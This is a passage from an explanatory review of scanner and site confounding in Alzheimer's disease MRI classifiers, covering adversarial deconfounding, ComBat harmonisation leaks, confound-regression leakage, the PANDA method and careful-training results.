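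MUCRAN's adversary also trained on patients and controls together, the arrangement that lowered accuracy in the experiment on adolescents. Removing age information from everyone's features may also have removed some signs of AD. *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* describes a related design that suppresses age and sex information in the image features but gives both to the classifier as separate inputs. The classifier can then account for the person's age when assessing tissue loss, and researchers can see what each input contributes.

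Adversarial networks are also hard to train. Leming and colleagues found that larger designs such as ResNet either failed to converge or did worse than a simple CNN. When they tried to remove several confounders with a scheme like Zhao and colleagues', training often collapsed.

Adversarial methods do not necessarily remove scanner information. *Reducing variations in multi-center Alzheimer's disease classification with convolutional adversarial autoencoder* (Cobbinah, Sorg and colleagues, 2022) reports 91.8% accuracy for AD against controls in ADNI. Its adversary is not given the scanner's identity and only pushes the compressed scans towards one bell-shaped distribution. This can make scans from different centres more alike, but it does not directly penalise a link between scanner and diagnosis. High accuracy in ADNI can't show that such a link is gone, because using it would also raise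 accuracy.

### When every patient comes from one site

No method can separate disease from scanner if all patients come from one hospital and all controls from another. Suppose hippocampal volume averages 6.0 cm³ at the patients' hospital and 7.0 cm³ at the controls' hospital. The data provide one equation with two unknowns:

disease effect + scanner effect = −1.0 cm³

The disease might account for the whole difference, or the scanner might, or the disease might reduce the measured volume by 1.5 cm³ while the scanner increases it by 0.5 cm³. Adding participants would make the estimate of −1.0 cm³ more precise but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

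If all patients were scanned at one hospital and all controls at another, matching fails because no patient and control share a hospital, and weighting fails because its formula divides by zero. ComBat removes the whole difference between the groups, including any caused by the disease. If the team sets ComBat to preserve the effect of diagnosis, the calculation has no unique solution, because hospital and diagnosis are the same variable.

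If all patients were scanned at one hospital and all controls at another, an adversary trained on everyone makes the network discard information about the diagnosis along with information about the hospital. An adversary trained only on controls has no hospital differences to learn, so it removes nothing. Zhao and colleagues warn that no purely data-driven method, including theirs, is guaranteed to work when two groups do not overlap on a confounder.

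Scanning healthy people at the patients' hospital lets researchers separate the scanner effect from the disease effect. If the brain volume being measured has a standard deviation of 0.8 cm³ among healthy people, 20 such scans would determine the scanner effect to within about 0.35 cm³. That is precise enough to distinguish a large disease effect on that volume from no effect. A CNN can use far subtler differences between scanners, so correcting whole images would require scanning more people.

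### Corrections that leak information

A correction can give a classifier information it should not have. For example, if researchers harmonise all the scans before dividing them into training and test sets, the test participants help determine the site averages. This probably changes little with hundreds of people per site, but in a site with ten people, each person moves the average by a tenth of their deviation.

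The leak is much more serious if the team also tells ComBat to keep the effect of diagnosis. Suppose AD lowers a volume by 1.0 cm³ and a scanner has a scale of 1.25. Two people of the same age and sex have the same measured volume on this scanner, but only one has an AD diagnosis. ComBat's formula gives them harmonised volumes that differ by:

β × (1 − 1/δ) = −1.0 × (1 − 0.8) = −0.2 cm³

Harmonisation that uses the diagnosis label can lower a patient's volume purely because of that label. If this happens to test participants across dozens of measurements, a classifier can partly recover the diagnosis from the correction. A hospital could not reproduce the result because it would need to know the diagnosis before harmonising the scan.

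Wachinger and colleagues ran ComBat on ADNI while preserving the effect of a cognitive test score, and found less evidence of confounding between brain volumes and that score. This may suit a study of how brain and cognition are related, but preserving the score's effect would be circular in a classifier. A safer approach for prediction is to estimate the site effects from controls in the training set, preserving only the effects of age and sex, and apply those estimates to everyone else.

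Hamdan and colleagues found a second kind of leak, which can occur even when researchers fit the correction on training data alone. They used a random forest to recognise attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in 126 people, and it had an AUC of 0.71. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score should have made the task harder or left it unchanged, but the AUC rose to 0.86. Regressing out depression alone raised it to 0.91.

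To find the cause, the researchers shuffled every feature between people, which destroys any real link to ADHD, and then repeated the correction for depression. The AUC was still 0.84. The signal could only have come from the correction, which had put information about depression scores into the features. People with ADHD had much higher depression scores, so the scores predicted the diagnosis well.

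For example, suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and averages 0.50 in people without depression and 0.52 in people with it. Regression subtracts each group's average, so the values become −0.50 or 0.50 in people without depression and −0.52 or 0.48 in people with it. The averages are now equal, as intended, but anyone can tell from a single value whether the person has depression. A linear model can't make much use of this, but a decision tree can separate −0.50 from −0.52 with a single split.

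Hamdan and colleagues showed the effect in a heart disease dataset, using the diagnosis itself as an extreme confounder. The decision tree had 117 nodes and an AUC of 0.74 before the correction, and five nodes and an AUC of 0.99 after it.

The speech features were continuous, so rounding could not explain the leak in them. The researchers attribute it to features with lopsided or double-peaked distributions. Subtracting an average can move one group's values into a gap between the other group's values, where a flexible model can pick them out. In simulations, the leak grew with the number of features. Fitting the regression only on healthy people did not prevent the leak, and a classifier using the shuffled speech features still had an AUC of 0.79.

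None of these data concern AD, but the same conditions are common in AD research: many brain measurements, skewed volumes such as those of the ventricles, and flexible classifiers. Hamdan and colleagues found no such leak in linear models. Higher accuracy after a correction does not prove that there is a leak, since removing noise can also make a disease easier to detect. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions after regressing out sex, age and education, and gives a leak as the suspected cause because these variables were strongly related to the test scores being predicted. A simple check is to shuffle the features and repeat the correction. A score above chance reveals a leak, but a score at chance does not rule one out, because shuffling can also destroy the distributions that cause it.

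### Aligning scans with cognitive scores

Bhat and colleagues designed PANDA to improve a scan classifier with data that only some participants have. It uses no scanner labels. They argue that cognitive scores do not depend on the MRI scanner, so a network whose features follow those scores should rely less on the scanner.

PANDA has two stages. The first trains one network on scans and another on three clinical scores, and brings their features together for the 378 training participants who have both. It then averages the score features of all people with AD, and separately those of all controls. These two averages, called prototypes, stay fixed. The second stage trains the scan network on all 844 participants with the loss:

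L = L_diagnosis + λ × L_prototype

The second term is low when a patient's scan features lie close to the AD prototype and a control's lie close to the CN prototype. PET scans and handwriting tests can supply further prototypes, each with its own term, but the finished classifier needs only the MRI scan.

| | Scan only | With cognitive scores | With scores and PET | With scores, PET and handwriting |
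|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls wrongly labelled AD, 1.5 T | 52.2% | 27.9% | 39.6% | 27.0% |
| Controls wrongly labelled AD, 3 T | 14.1% | 13.8% | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| AUC, 1.5 T | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.736 | 0.783 |
| AUC, 3 T | 0.814 | 0.804 | 0.886 | 0.894 |
| Sensitivity, all scans | 63.2% | 56.3% | 75.0% | 68.1% |

With cognitive scores, the network's false alarms at 1.5 T fell by nearly half, but the AUC there barely changed, so the network had not become much better at telling patients from controls. Overall sensitivity fell by seven percentage points, and balanced accuracy stayed at 69%. The network raised about nine fewer false alarms among 37 controls but missed about three more of the 48 patients. These results suggest that the scores mostly shifted the decision threshold.

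However, the shift mainly affected 1.5 T scans. False alarms at 3 T hardly changed, whereas a stricter threshold for all scans would have reduced them too. Lower scores at 1.5 T would be expected if the network had stopped using 1.5 T as a sign of AD. Healthy people scanned at 1.5 T benefit from fewer false alarms, even though the network detects the disease no better.

The version with all three kinds of extra data improved both sensitivity and specificity. It also raised the overall AUC from 0.789 to 0.868, which a change of threshold alone could not do. The AUC at 1.5 T also rose, but that group had only 61 people, so part of the rise could be chance.

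It is unclear why PANDA works. In the second stage, every patient has the same target regardless of their test scores, so L_prototype adds no information about a person beyond the diagnosis. A network could minimize this loss by using field strength. Adding the handwriting data also helped, even though it came from 174 people outside ADNI. The benefit may come from the first stage, or from having fixed targets of any kind. Training with two arbitrary points in place of the prototypes would help decide between these explanations.

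A better network achieved some of the same gains without PANDA. The fully trainable CNN had an AUC of 0.800 at 1.5 T from scans alone, compared with 0.783 for the full PANDA version built on the weaker network. Adding cognitive scores to this CNN still reduced its false-alarm rate at 1.5 T from 33.3% to 19.8%, with no change in AUC. A method can easily lower its false-alarm rate by missing more people with AD. HeMIS, another method in the comparison, had a rate of only 17.1% at 1.5 T but found fewer than half of the people with AD.

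### Careful training without a correction

Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023), in *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, argue that much of the problem comes from poor technique. They classified AD from unharmonised brain measurements in a collection that includes ADNI, AIBL and a cohort from Pennsylvania. A basic neural network had an AUC of 0.924 but did better for women than for men, and worse for people over 80.

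The researchers then prepared the data more carefully, for example by transforming skewed measurements and marking missing values, and searched systematically for good training settings. With these changes, the same kind of network again had an AUC of 0.924, but differences between sexes and between age groups were no longer statistically significant. Differences between races and between studies had not been significant even for the basic network. A combination of several models reached an AUC of 0.935 and had smaller differences between groups in true and false positive rates.

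These results strongly support trying careful training first, since it discards no participants and did not lower accuracy. The comparison between studies is also relevant to scanner field strength, because it treats ADNI's first phase, whose scans were mostly 1.5 T, as a separate study. If the classifiers had recognised AD much less well at one field strength, the AUCs for the first and later phases should have differed.

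But the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equality, because it rests on only five test sets. The standardised difference between the sexes fell from 1.13 for the basic network to 0.69 for the carefully trained one, and statisticians usually call 0.4 large. Careful training therefore reduced the gap without clearly closing it. In *Reply to Holm et al* (2023), the three researchers answer critics by stressing that they claim to have mitigated bias, not eliminated it.

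Equal AUCs also do not rule out a scanner shortcut that shifts all scores at one field strength. Wang and colleagues compared error rates between groups, which can expose such a shift, but did not group people by scanner. Their results come from brain measurements and may not carry over to CNNs that take whole images as input. Careful tuning would not make a CNN less likely to use traces of the scanner, because these also improve its score on any validation set with the same imbalance.
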